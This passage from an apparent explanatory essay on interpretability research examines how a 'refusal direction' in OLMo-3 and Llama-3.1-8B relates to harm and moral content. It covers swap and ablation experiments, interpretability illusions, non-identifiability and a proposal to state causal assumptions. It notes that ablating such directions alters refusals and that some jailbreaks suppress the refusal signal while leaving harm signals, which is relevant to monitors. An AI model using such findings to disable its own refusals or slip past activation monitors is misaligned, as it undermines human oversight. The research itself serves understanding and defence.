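Swapping a single harm direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, about as much as swapping any number of moral directions. Swapping random directions gave almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm rather than the wider moral content that the model uses to judge right and wrong. About three quarters of what moves the refusal projection lies outside the moral directions.

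The 42 pairs of requests were too few to show reliably whether the two columns differ, and the figures for judgement come from a separate set of pairs. After Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the moral subspace, swapping the rest still caused about half as much movement along the refusal direction as swapping the whole subspace, although this effect was too small for the test to detect reliably. The test measures that movement, not whether the model refuses. If the refusal direction is misnamed, the test shows what causes movement along it rather than what causes refusal.

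An experiment on OLMo-3 gives some reason to doubt that "refusal direction" is an accurate name. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from one layer's output, refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Removing random directions changed nothing. A different edit, which stopped part of the model from writing along a refusal direction, eliminated refusals on a similar test. Later layers can write a direction back after it has been removed from one layer, which might account for some of the difference between the two edits but not for the new refusals.

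Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result in the interchange test. At layer 12, the transfer was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, while the harm direction alone gave 0.59. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral content. Ablating its refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral questions from 75 to 60 percent, while random ablations left it at about 75 percent. The same kind of ablation caused no similar drop in OLMo-3.

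Reblitz-Richardson used layer 12 for Llama because refusal seems to be determined at an earlier layer there than in OLMo-3. Swapping in harmless content lowered Llama's refusal projection at layers 8 to 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, where the main OLMo-3 test was run. The choice of layer also matters for OLMo-3, whose transfer at layer 12 was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than in the table. The difference in where refusal is determined explains why the Llama test has to use an earlier layer, but not why Llama's refusals would depend on broader moral content. The models differ in data and training, and two models are too few to tell which difference matters.

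### An intervention can open a pathway the model doesn't use

Swapping part of an activation can also mislead in a way that more prompts wouldn't reveal. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

In an invented model, the activations have three numbers. The first tracks harm, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in normal use, though changing it would affect later layers. The third also tracks harm and is the one the model uses. The refusal score is the third number plus twice the second.

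| Request | First | Second | Third | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless, after the swap | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A researcher tests the direction halfway between the first two axes, $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$. The harmful request has a component of 0.71 along it, and the harmless one has −0.71. Replacing the harmless request's component with the harmful one's adds 1 to both its first and second numbers, which raises its score from −1 to 1. The swap reproduces the entire effect of harm on refusal without changing the third number, which normally carries that effect.

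Ablation is misleading too. Removing this direction changes the harmful activation to $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and the harmless one to $(-0.5, 0.5, -1)$. Both now score 0, so the direction looks necessary for telling the two requests apart. The researcher can expose the problem by testing the direction's two parts separately. Swapping or ablating only the first number does nothing because later layers ignore it, and doing the same to only the second does nothing because it is 0 in both requests. Swapping the full direction also sets the second number to 1, a value that never occurs in normal use.

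In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it includes some explanations that anyone would want to accept. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its interventions. The two groups disagree about how often a successful swap misleads and what to call it when it does, but the arithmetic in the example holds either way. A successful swap alone therefore can't show which pathway the model normally uses.

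The refusal direction is less prone to this problem than a direction found by optimising its effect on the output. In the example, the difference in means is $(2, 0, 2)$. The second entry is zero because the second number is the same in both requests. The first entry is 2 even though the first number has no effect on refusal, so a direction that works perfectly under ablation can still be partly irrelevant. Ablating one direction at every layer could also disturb layers where it represents something else.

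### Why more of the same evidence doesn't help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* connects three familiar failures (false discoveries, findings that don't generalise and estimates that vary too much) to a fourth, non-identifiability. An explanation is non-identifiable if the available evidence would look the same under a rival explanation.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so repeated weighing can't tell them apart, but a magnet can. Similarly, if concepts such as topic and sentiment always change together in the data, an analysis can recover their combination but not each concept separately.

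When a model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, repeating an ablation on such prompts can't show whether a direction represents harm or refusal. Distinguishing them requires a different kind of test, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues in which recognising harm and refusing called for opposite replies.

Someone who builds a monitor around a direction needs to know whether it represents harm or refusal, because some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harm signal in place. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants to know only whether removing the direction disables a model's refusals.

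### Should papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification". A validation result shows what changed after an intervention. Concluding that a particular mechanism caused the change requires further assumptions, for instance that the intervention didn't open a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

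- State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
- Name the strategy that supports it.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section.
- Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what would count against it.
- Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

They borrow the practice from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the conditions under which their data can reveal it. They audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a validation measure instead.

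They then had two people code 30 papers, and again they report no such section in any of them. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text contains a section on assumptions, so the larger audit adds little to the smaller one. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26). The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts.

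Applied to the refusal claim, the list of assumptions might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Claim that remains if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation doesn't disturb anything else that refusal needs | Most benchmark scores barely changed, but the tests could have missed small losses | Ablation stops refusals, for reasons not yet known |
| No other direction would work as well | Later studies report several that do | A direction controls refusal, but it isn't the only one |
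| Harmful requests stand for refusals in general | Many refusals of other kinds survive ablation | The direction controls refusals of harmful requests |
| The direction represents the decision to refuse | Arditi and colleagues leave this open | The direction controls refusal, perhaps by representing harm |

Writing a list of these assumptions would have changed the refusal paper's title but none of its main measurements. The word "single" depends on the second assumption, which the paper didn't test, and the use of "refusal" without qualification depends on the third. The fourth would have appeared somewhere more prominent than the discussion of limitations.

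The list would take up about a page, but testing the assumptions takes more work. Checking the third requires new prompts and new judges for several kinds of refusal. No finite search can confirm the second because there is always another direction to try, so authors could only report how hard they had looked. The list would also leave out any weakness that nobody has thought of yet.

Lin and Liu respond to the objection that such sections would become boilerplate by asking reviewers to insist on assumptions that could turn out to be false. In response to the view that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, they exempt papers that describe their results without causal language. Authors could abuse that exemption by replacing "mediates" with a vaguer word that readers will understand the same way. A plain statement such as "ablating this direction reduced refusals on these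 prompts" is still causal, but it needs far fewer assumptions than a claim about the mechanism of refusal.
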